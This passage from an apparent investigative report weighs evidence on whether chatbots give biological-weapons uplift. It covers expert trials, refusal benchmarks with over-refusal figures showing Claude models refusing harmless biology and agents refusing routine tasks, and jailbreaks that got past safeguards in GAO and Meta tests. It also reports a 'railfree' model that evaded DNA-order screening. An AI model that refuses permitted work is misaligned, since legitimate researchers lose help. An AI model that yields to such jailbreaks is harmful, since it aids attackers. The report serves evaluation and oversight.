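| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol had two critical failures, and Anthropic had set its threshold for a notable capability at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The differences between models are uncertain because the groups were small and the people with Opus 4.5 could spread their hours over four days instead of three.

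This trial helps explain how the Midwestern scientist could say both that the Deep Research protocol contained errors and that it could have significantly helped someone. A protocol with four critical failures is useless to someone who can't find them, but a virologist who can find them could treat it as a draft and correct them. Google's tool used a different model, so its protocol may have had more or fewer failures.

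Anthropic also asked its panel of experts to rate Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, defined as specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic published these ratings in the same month as the Times article. They are consistent with its statement to Inc. that the transcripts offered no actionable assistance, because the experts used a version without safeguards and a stronger model than most people could use. But they mean that Anthropic could not have based its denial on AI being generally unable to help trained people.

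Anthropic's assessments changed considerably in about a year. In May 2025, according to the company, an expert who spent two days testing Claude Opus 4 judged that it was unlikely to give experts a substantially concerning amount of help. By June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success.

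One of the trials behind that judgement is relevant to Kuhn's remark about turning a virus into a weapon. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned a catastrophic biological attack with help from Mythos 5. They reported the most help with delivering and spreading the agent and the least with acquiring and producing it. Every plan had at least one critical gap. The teams rated the help themselves, and Mythos 5, which they used without its safeguards, is much newer than the model Esvelt used. Still, the result suggests that the balloon conversation was about a part of planning an attack where chatbots are comparatively useful.

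Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise about crops. Six biologists, each working with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect plants from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

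There were only six teams, so chance or individual talent could explain the ranking. The exercise was also about defence, and nobody grew a plant to test the designs. But few other trials deal with agriculture, the subject of two of Esvelt's examples. If Mythos 5 can stand in for a specialist in protecting crops, it might also provide expertise to someone who wants to destroy them. The exercise is not evidence that the much older model in the Times's test could do the same.

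Anthropic tested the model's help with chemistry, which is relevant to the rodent toxin, by comparing seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. Those with the model received significantly more help, and their plans looked plausible on paper. But the model made arithmetic errors and could not reliably write or check molecular notation. If Claude's toxin recipe contained an error of that kind, it would support Sanderford's distinction between plausible text and what someone would need to act. No published assessment of the recipe addresses whether it did.

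In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the public evidence for the second conclusion and noted that the conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people found the model's strategic judgement and ideas lacking.

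All of these trials with trained scientists stopped at a written plan. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would work. No published trial appears to have measured what experienced biologists could make in a laboratory with and without a chatbot. Such a trial could use a harmless virus, as Hong and colleagues did, and would come much closer to testing the people Kuhn and Palacios were worried about.

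## Independent refusal tests, April to July 2026

Google's claim that its newest models would refuse is easier to check than its claim that the older answers were harmless, because testers can ask each model a fixed set of questions and count how many it declines to answer, without needing a laboratory. Several groups did this between April and July 2026. They found that Google's newer models refused far more questions than its models of a year earlier, but still answered many that biosecurity specialists wanted refused.

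### The "new report" on Google's latest model

After Google's reply, the Times cited a "new report" that ranked Google's latest model below other leading chatbots on refusals, but the text in The Star names neither the report nor the model.

The best match is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the day before the article. Meta compared its own chatbot with three American rivals on the first version of BioTIER, a set of biology prompts from SecureBio. Meta AI refused 98.0% of the 501 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 95.4%, GPT-5.4 74.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.5%, though a summary table in the same report gives 59.2% for Gemini. Two Chinese models refused far fewer prompts than Gemini, so the report matches only if the Times meant the big American chatbots.

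Meta was promoting its own product, but SecureBio later found the same order among the three rivals. Gemini also refused least under each of five well-known jailbreaks, with rates from 56.4% to 84.9%. Four of the five made it refuse more often than the plain question did, perhaps because the wording looked suspicious. The weakness seems specific to biology, since Gemini refused 96.6% of Meta's prompts about chemical weapons, more than GPT-5.4 did.

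A paper from three weeks earlier, *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026), is less relevant because it tested Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of 3.1 Pro, and did not rank the chatbots on refusing high-risk prompts. Most of the questions were harmless, and Richter counted the numbers in each answer, such as times, temperatures and volumes. Gemini gave more numbers than ChatGPT or Claude on 78% of the questions. It also missed hints of bad intent in several other questions, so Richter then held four conversations about dangerous materials with Gemini alone.

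One of those conversations may bear on the arrest in India, because it took place in AI Mode, a chatbot on Google's search page that could be what the Times meant by "AI-powered Google searches." Richter used it without logging in and got from growing plants in pots to extracting a toxin within 11 prompts. Richter did not print the conversations but had Gemini mark a list of statements about them as true or false, so readers can't judge how accurate or detailed the answers were.

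Gemini 3.1 Pro was very probably Google's leading model on 29 April. Google had announced it in February, and on 8 April Fortune (2026) used it for comparison in an article on the launch of Meta's Muse Spark. The next Google model in SecureBio's test records is Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested on 21 May. That model may have been released before it was tested, and Google may have released smaller models in between, but none of these sources mentions a newer leading model in April.

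### How BioTIER works

Marshall and colleagues describe a later version of BioTIER with 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. A public chatbot should refuse 398 of the prompts. Of those, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which the researchers would withhold from almost everyone, and 149 concern dual-use research, which they would open to verified scientists. A chatbot should answer the other 144, which cover ordinary biology and harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Several AI companies helped pay for the work, but Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part in choosing the prompts or analysing the results.

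The 398 prompts cover most of the subjects in the Times article, including historical pandemic viruses, new toxins, crop diseases and vulnerable public places. The dual-use subjects include how particles drift through the air. By that standard, ChatGPT probably should have kept refusing Esvelt's request instead of going on to model the pollen, though OpenAI saw no meaningful danger in the exchange.

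The researchers sent every prompt to 52 models, ten times each, as a single message without follow-up. They recorded a refusal if the developer's service reported blocking the request. Otherwise three small models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judged by majority vote whether the answer contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for. The three agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded. Warnings did not affect the score. A partial answer counted as an answer, but general remarks alone counted as a refusal.

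### Refusal rates for the three companies

The table shows the average share of the 398 prompts that each model refused over the ten runs, with the approximate number in brackets. Marshall and colleagues retested only some of the models.

| Model | First test | Refused | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 May | 95.5% (380) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% (378) | 95.0% (378) |
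| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% (267) | 52.3% (208) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% (181) | 73.5% (293) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 April | 41.1% (164) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 April | 28.1% (112) | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 7 April | about 9–12% (36–48) | – |

Google's newer models refuse more than its older ones. The Gemini 2.5 models declined only about one prompt in ten, so if Esvelt was using one of them, it is not surprising that he got answers. But on 11 May, less than two weeks after the Times printed Google's reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered about 217 of the 398 prompts. Refusals also didn't rise with every release. Gemini 3 Flash, a preview from December 2025, refused 54.3%, while the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash refused less than half.

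These figures do not disprove what Google said about the virus protocol. Marshall and colleagues tested the models through developer services, and Google may filter conversations in its own app more heavily.

By 2 July Gemini 3.1 Pro was refusing about 112 more prompts than in May, although it was nominally the same model. All its refusals in May had come from the model itself, but almost all of those in July came from a filter on Google's service. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the improvement to that filter. Gemini's score on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two percentage points, so on this test the filter blocked many more dangerous requests with little effect on other users. Google apparently had not put it in place when it replied to the Times. SecureBio does not say, in the paper or its summary, whether the article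 influenced the change.

The results fit well with Anthropic's statement that its latest models have stronger safeguards. Opus 4.7 answered only about 18 of the 398 prompts. Nearly half of the prompts it usually answered belonged to a single theme, which Marshall and colleagues withhold for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, so the gap is not unique to Anthropic.

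Sonnet 4, the older model that Claude's app was offering when it paused a conversation, did much worse. It answered at least about 268 prompts that Opus 4.7 refused. If Sanderford meant that older models refuse more, she was wrong about these two. Anthropic's remaining argument is that a weaker model's answers are of little use to an attacker. The app might not have offered Sonnet 4 for all 268 prompts, because it did so when a filter stopped the conversation, and Opus 4.7 may have declined some prompts itself.

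In May, GPT-5.5 refused less often than two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 (73.4%) and GPT-5.4 (73.3%). In July, it refused about 59 fewer prompts than it had in May. (SecureBio's summary attributes this drop to GPT-5.5 Pro, but the paper lists a second test only for GPT-5.5.) Marshall and colleagues do not give a reason for the drop. OpenAI may have loosened its filters so that biologists could get more help with dual-use work. It had little to gain on the harmless prompts, because GPT-5.5 was already answering about 98% or more of them.

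A refusal also protects less when another chatbot will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts. Only ten prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models. An attacker whom Claude refuses can therefore get an answer elsewhere, though it may be worse. SecureBio estimates that the best downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones in ability.

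### The cost to harmless users

Sanderford said that Anthropic accepted "some over-refusal", and BioTIER provides a rough measure of it. Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of the 144 permitted prompts, so it refused about 31 harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98%.

Marshall and colleagues argue that these mistakes cluster around sensitive subjects, such as how pathogens evolve or how laboratories manage biological safety. Their breakdown mostly supports this. Opus 4.7 refused 28 of the permitted prompts in at least seven runs out of ten. These were 21 of the 60 prompts on sensitive subjects, but also seven of the 84 on ordinary biology, including questions about parasitology and immunology. The researchers also found that Anthropic's models were more inclined than others to refuse conceptual questions, while Google's and OpenAI's recent models mainly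 refused practical ones.

Stricter safeguards need not block this many permitted prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% of the dangerous prompts, nearly as many as Opus 4.7, and answered at least 86% of the permitted ones.

AI agents, which carry out a research task in many steps, have the same problem. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* presents BioSecBench-Refusal, which has 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional projects that conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software around it, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. These rates aren't comparable with BioTIER's, because a concealed hazard is harder to spot than an open request, but they suggest that some safeguards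 respond more to a task's subject than to its purpose. LatchBio quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 as a daily experience "of frustration".

### Why RefusalBench ranks the models differently

In protein design, scientists increasingly use a chatbot to run a series of specialised programs, and a single refusal can halt the work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on this kind of research in May 2026. It used 141 prompts in 47 groups of three, with only the biological target changing within each group. For example, the first prompt might ask for a protein that binds to a human receptor, the second for one that binds to part of a dangerous bacterium, and the third for one that binds to a toxin. Each model received every prompt five times.

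Opus 4.7 refused 91% of these prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8%, according to the online leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*. Claude is again far stricter, as in BioTIER. But Opus 4.7 refused 77% even of the prompts about harmless human targets, compared with 4% for Gemini. The researchers therefore rank models by Youden's J, which measures how well a model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones:

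J = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. The leaderboard's dangerous prompts are 15 extra ones that any model ought to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 96% of these, so its J is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92, the third best on the leaderboard. Opus 4.7 refused all of them, but its J is only 1.00 − 0.77 = 0.23.

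The order changes if the calculation uses the dual-use prompts, such as the one about the toxin, instead of the 15 extra ones. The paper's abstract appears to do this, since it gives xAI's Grok 4.20 a J of 0.787, close to the difference between the model's refusal rates for dual-use and harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J with the 15 extra prompts | J with the dual-use prompts |
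|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 17% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Gemini goes from well above Opus 4.7 to below it. Which version is fairer depends on whether a chatbot should refuse the dual-use prompts. Weidener and colleagues set the level of risk by the target alone, but a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so Gemini may have been right to answer many of these prompts. BioTIER's specialists chose prompts whose answers they considered dangerous in themselves, so answering them counts against Gemini.

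Results on the 15 extra prompts also give Google's statement some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of them in the same month that it refused only 45.5% of BioTIER's 398. Many of BioTIER's requests are indirect, and some of those are set in realistic research scenarios. Gemini seems to have caught the most obviously dangerous requests and missed many less obvious ones. A request for a complete protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic is fairly obviously dangerous, so Google's statement that its newest models would refuse it is plausible despite Gemini's BioTIER result.

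GPT-5.5 refused 58% of RefusalBench's harmless prompts but hardly any of BioTIER's, so its safeguards may be far more sensitive to protein design than to biology in general. Background instructions can also affect refusal rates. In a smaller experiment that varied these instructions, Weidener and colleagues found that the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models shifted by between 26.7 and 86.7 percentage points, while those of the two Claude models shifted by at most 6.7.

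Claude's consistency probably comes from its classifiers. The judges identified safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of its refusals, and the researchers concluded that Claude was returning a few standard refusals instead of reasoning about each case. If classifiers did produce most of these refusals, Anthropic's app would probably have responded to many of the same requests by offering an older model.

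### Whether the answers would help an attacker

None of these tests measures uplift. Marshall and colleagues describe their refusal rates as a limit on how much information a model could give away, and they did not check whether the answers were accurate or detailed enough to use. A model that answers 90% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts but makes serious mistakes might help an attacker less than one that answers 5% of them correctly. The tests therefore can't settle the dispute between Sanderford and Esvelt over the rodent toxin, or show whether Google's biologists were right that the Gemini chats were harmless.

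The yes-or-no score also doesn't show when an answer combines caution with help. Weidener and colleagues found this pattern in nine of the 18 leading models they asked about dual-use targets.

BioTIER's single messages also don't test whether a model gives in when a user keeps asking, as ChatGPT did with Esvelt. Meta ran a test closer to his approach, using an automated attacker that adapted its requests over several turns. The attacker succeeded 81.7% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. Those requests covered harmful content in general, so the rates for biology may differ, but the results suggest that testing only a chatbot's first answer can make it look safer than it is.

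SecureBio maintains a public tracker and plans to add new models as they appear. The published paper's results end on 2 July 2026. Scores for three of the four models that the researchers tested twice changed by at least 12 percentage points within two months, so the paper's scores are a poor guide to how any chatbot behaves in December.

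## What later events showed, June to December 2026

In April, Alexandra Sanderford told the Times that Anthropic accepted "some over-refusal". The company accepted much more of it six weeks later, on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, with filters that kept the model from answering almost any question about biology.

### Fable 5 and ordinary biology

Fable 5 belongs to Mythos, the class of models that Anthropic had withheld from the general public in April, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). An Anthropic product manager told Fortune that the company now felt comfortable releasing a Mythos-class model because it had more confidence in its guardrails.

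For biology, the main guardrail was a classifier that screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so testers who didn't search the logs could credit Fable 5 with answers that Opus 4.8 had written.

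The nurse's question about disinfectants would probably have triggered this classifier, and Opus 4.8 would have answered it. The switch to Opus 4.8 would have been less useful to an attacker than the one the Times found in the spring, which was probably to Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 refused far fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts than Opus 4.8 did.

Anthropic's argument for the fallback changed too. In April its spokesperson told Inc. that the older models "would not provide meaningful uplift". By August, the fallback for biology was a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic described as unable to provide "as much assistance to a malicious user" as Fable 5. This claim is weaker because Opus 5 could help an attacker a good deal and still help less than Fable 5. The arrangement now depends more on Opus 5's safeguards than on its lack of knowledge.

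An anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, that the filters stopped people from asking Fable 5 about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. By then Anthropic had taken the model down, following a US government directive to suspend access for foreign nationals. Fable 5 was available again by early August, when Anthropic in effect confirmed the complaint. It said its new filters would interrupt some uses far less often, including interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning about biology.

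The biologist also objected that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's claims about biological danger, because the company withholds the questions, the model's answers and the grading details. The biologist instead looked at BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic test of data analysis in biology that people can apply to see. One question was about which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it were from mice. The biologist had checked only some of the questions and acknowledged that a few of the criticisms might be wrong. Errors in this test are also weak evidence of errors in the secret ones. But the objection about secrecy also applies to Anthropic's reply in April. The company asked the public to believe that the Times transcripts were harmless, and later that Fable 5 was dangerous, but published too little for outsiders to check either judgement.

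The post argues more broadly that slow experiments limit progress in biology more than a shortage of intelligence does, so a cleverer model will not suddenly make anyone much more dangerous. If this is right, it supports the companies' denials in April and counts against Anthropic's caution in June. The argument borrows heavily from essays by Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI developers and sponsored the post.

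Anthropic defended the blocking on 7 August. It wrote that it had "intentionally launched" Fable 5 in this state, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because its tests showed that the model could significantly help an attacker. It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Anthropic also argued that harmful and beneficial research can look identical. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed a common blood-pressure drug from the toxic parts of a snake's venom.

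In 2025 Anthropic designed its safeguards mainly against people without expertise. In August 2026 it also wrote about sophisticated actors who can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, and it cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Disguised requests are much harder for a classifier to catch than a novice's request for a complete virus protocol.

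To reduce the false alarms, Anthropic rewrote the constitution that defines what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic did not give the starting rate, so the figure doesn't show how often biology questions still trigger the classifier. The new classifier still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional research in biology. Vetted professionals can, however, get Claude models with looser biology safeguards through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

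In June, Anthropic apologised for a safeguard that had silently downgraded some requests about developing advanced AI, and admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It did not apologise for the biology filters.

### The letter to Congress and OpenAI's biodefence plan

A few days before Fable 5 came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their sales and keep records of orders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, does not name a Google executive among the signatories. The signatories warned of "a real possibility" that the lack of knowledge that has kept most bad actors from biological weapons will meaningfully erode. This is compatible with what OpenAI and Anthropic said in April about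 particular transcripts, but much less reassuring. Screening would work whatever a chatbot had revealed, since someone with the virus protocol from Deep Research would still have to buy the genetic pieces. Some sellers already screen voluntarily, and two of them signed the letter. The same month, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a plan to give government scientists, national laboratories and other trusted institutions its most capable biology models, including GPT-Rosalind, introduced in April. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw this access, which excludes dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful. The plan partly matches Esvelt's proposal to reserve sensitive biology for approved users, but OpenAI did not promise in it to withhold more from everyone else.

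### What the Journal reported about ChatGPT's users

According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, The Wall Street Journal reported in late July that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. The Times had instead described what scientists could get from chatbots when they were looking for weaknesses. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other large AI companies. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

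Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow.

Summaries of the Journal's article differ on when users asked the questions. Pearl places them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder dates them from that summer onward. The South Korean newspaper Electronic Times agrees with The Decoder. Its report, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), dates the questions to the period after a ChatGPT upgrade that summer. Either way, OpenAI probably knew about a good number of these users when it answered the Times in April. It is less clear whether OpenAI also knew by then that experts considered some of the answers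 accurate, because the summaries do not date the review.

OpenAI had known for some time that its models might do more than repeat what a search engine finds. *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Fortune, 2025) quotes a July 2025 post in which OpenAI's Boaz Barak responded to people who believed the models did only that. "That may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today," he wrote, and he called the risk "very real". Nine months later, OpenAI's spokesperson said the suspect in India had sought information already accessible online. They may both have been right, since Barak was writing about what the models could do and the spokesperson was describing what one man had asked. But her comment did not address the possibility Barak had raised, that a chatbot adds to what a person could find by searching.

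The Journal also reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. This seems to conflict with the High rating for gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5*, and with the same rating for later models. The change may have applied to an internal rating, or to versions of GPT-5 other than gpt-5-thinking. If OpenAI weakened the safeguards on some versions, its April remark about working with biologists and the government to add appropriate safeguards left out something important.

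Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could obstruct health researchers. This concern is reasonable, and Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows the effect of giving it little weight. The instruction might explain why GPT-5.5 refused fewer of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in July than in May, but nobody has established that it caused the drop.

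OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and had no legal duty to. It told the Journal that it refers such questions to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger. This matches the policy it published in June 2025 of telling the police in egregious cases. Either none of the hundreds of users met that standard or the company applied it very strictly.

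There are good arguments for a strict standard. Novelists, students and worried parents ask about poisons, and Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in June 2026, so if even one in a million asked such questions, that would be more than 900 people. The police could do little with a long list of people who were only curious. But suspending an account does not stop someone OpenAI considers dangerous from opening another or using a different chatbot, and if they were banned after getting a detailed answer, they still have that information.

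OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The suspensions support the claim that it can identify these attempts. They support the claim that it can disrupt them only where the company acted before users got the information they wanted, and in some cases it evidently did not. OpenAI did not say whether it had detected the Indian suspect, an omission that is more noticeable given the suspensions.

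How much the answers helped anyone is a separate question. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. But the companies' best evidence about novices, the laboratory trial, was about building a virus. Most of the questions were about poisons, many of which require far less skill, so the trial is a poor basis for dismissing those questions.

### The scientists whom Anthropic blocked

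On 10 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). The cases appeared in a long report on misuse of its models over the previous eight months. They involved people who already had training, the group Jens Kuhn and Gustavo Palacios had worried about in the Times article.

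Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and the biological agents they were studying. This was partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do, Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The scientists had got around the controls that keep people in certain regions from using Claude, and had disguised the purpose of their work to evade its safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the research.

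Volz describes a case from May 2026 in which a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on a mosquito-borne virus. The scientist planned to engineer mutations that would make the virus more harmful as it repeatedly infected live animals. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help scientists develop vaccines but can also produce more dangerous viruses. Anthropic was worried partly because it could tell that the scientist meant to do the work at a military research institute.

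That does not establish what the research was for. Armed forces study dangerous pathogens to protect their troops, and the United States Army has had a biodefence laboratory for decades. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," said Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. He told Volz that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon and kill everyone. Anthropic therefore had to judge from the subject, the institution and the attempts at concealment. The concealment is suspicious, but a vaccine researcher in a blocked country would also have to hide their location to use Claude. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for hiding the purpose of the research.

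Two outsiders who read the report before its release drew firmer conclusions. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who worked on biological threats, called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought they supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both may have had details that Anthropic did not publish. Still, Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's, because the company could not say whether the research was legitimate.

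Anthropic told the Times that its evaluations in 2025 had found its older models not yet able to help meaningfully with dangerous biological research, but that its current models could complete more complex scientific work and so needed tighter safeguards. This is close to the company's defence of the fallback in April. Volz does not report which model each scientist used. The scientist who wanted help with the grant application was working in May, before Fable 5 came out, so probably used Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or an older model.

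The May case is a little hard to reconcile with Sanderford's comment on the gap between a plausible toxin recipe and what someone would need to act. A grant application is also far from a weapon, and the scientist would still have had to win the money and do the experiments, but Anthropic closed the account anyway. It would presumably answer that the scientist had concealed information and was tied to a military institute, while Esvelt was a known scientist testing its product. But this means that the danger of an answer depends a good deal on who receives it, and no one can tell that from the text of a transcript, which is what the companies' joint denial in April was about.

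The September cases also count in Anthropic's favour because the company could now show that it enforced its usage policy and had found and removed people who were trying to hide, although it could not show how many it had missed. As a remedy, Weber proposed restricting AI capable of such research to trusted scientists, much as Esvelt had proposed in April.

### The Government Accountability Office's test

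The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, ran the most independent check on the chatbots' general safeguards. Its investigators posed as attackers in spring 2026 and published the results on 18 November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, they obtained feasible plans for attacks, none involving biology, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots helped with bombings designed to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped with attacks on the electrical grid.

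ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) dates the experiment to April, the month of the Times article, so the investigators probably used models of about the same generation as those in the article. GAO redacted the details of the models and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. It assigned the scenarios at random and tested each chatbot once. Four successes in four tests show that all the companies had a problem, but they cannot be used to compare the companies or estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

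Every chatbot's safeguards worked at some point, refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, depending on the test. GAO's investigators got past them with common techniques and had a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. The Times had reported a similar result from its own jailbreak of ChatGPT, and OpenAI replied that it regularly monitored for such vulnerabilities. GAO's result is stronger evidence that monitoring was not enough, because it covers four products and the investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

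GAO also concluded that the information in the plans was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it within hours, when the same work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. Google had defended the Gemini chats by telling the Times that the information in them was public and harmless. The information in GAO's tests was also public, yet the plans were feasible. GAO did not compare its investigators with a group that had only the internet, so the saving of weeks or months is an estimate rather than a measurement of uplift.

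The result does not apply directly to biological weapons. Bombings and shootings require less laboratory skill than making a virus, so a good plan brings the attacker closer to success than it would with a virus. The safeguards also differ, since a request about the electrical grid would not necessarily trigger the classifiers that Anthropic built for biological and similar weapons. GAO therefore tested mainly how well the models refuse in general and how quickly the companies notice a determined user.

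The four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. They also said they had all improved their models and safeguards since the tests. Google's claim of improvement has some outside support, because by July a filter on its service had greatly increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in biology. The companies had promised constant improvement in April too, but they had also denied then that the conversations could enable harm. ABC News reports no such denial about GAO's plans. GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked, which may have given them more information than the Times did. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told reporters that the companies had assured the agency they were working on the problem, but he still concluded that the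 technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

### Safeguards on later models

The models kept improving in biology after April. SecureBio, which had tested GPT-5.5, also tested a later OpenAI model before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch got the highest score yet on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. It also did well on longer tasks, such as reproducing published AI tools for biology and designing proteins.

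A variant that SecureBio calls "railfree", apparently one without the usual safeguards, found a way to evade some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on screening to stop whatever the chatbots let through, and gives Congress a reason to ask how well the screening works as well as whether sellers do it.

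By late 2026 Anthropic's leading public model was Claude Fable 5.2. In its support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic puts the model in the Mythos class with Fable 5 and 5.1, and warns that without strong safeguards people could misuse these models to create biological weapons, with catastrophic results. Anthropic had reached a similar view of Mythos 5.1 in September.

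Classifiers check every request to Fable 5.2 and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. This makes them more likely than a filter on single messages to detect where a conversation like Esvelt's is going, but they may also block a harmless request because of something in a document the user did not write. In biology, they are meant to block a large fraction of dual-use requests, including those in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic still does not recommend the Fable models for professional work in these fields.

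A blocked biology request usually goes to Opus 5. In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off, and a notice identifies the model that answered. The conversation then stays with Opus 5 until the user switches back. Developers have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic charges them for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, and says this disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. An attacker who tries thousands of wordings pays for each blocked attempt, as does a biologist whose harmless question sets off the filter. Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that biology was among the categories with the fewest false alarms as of September.

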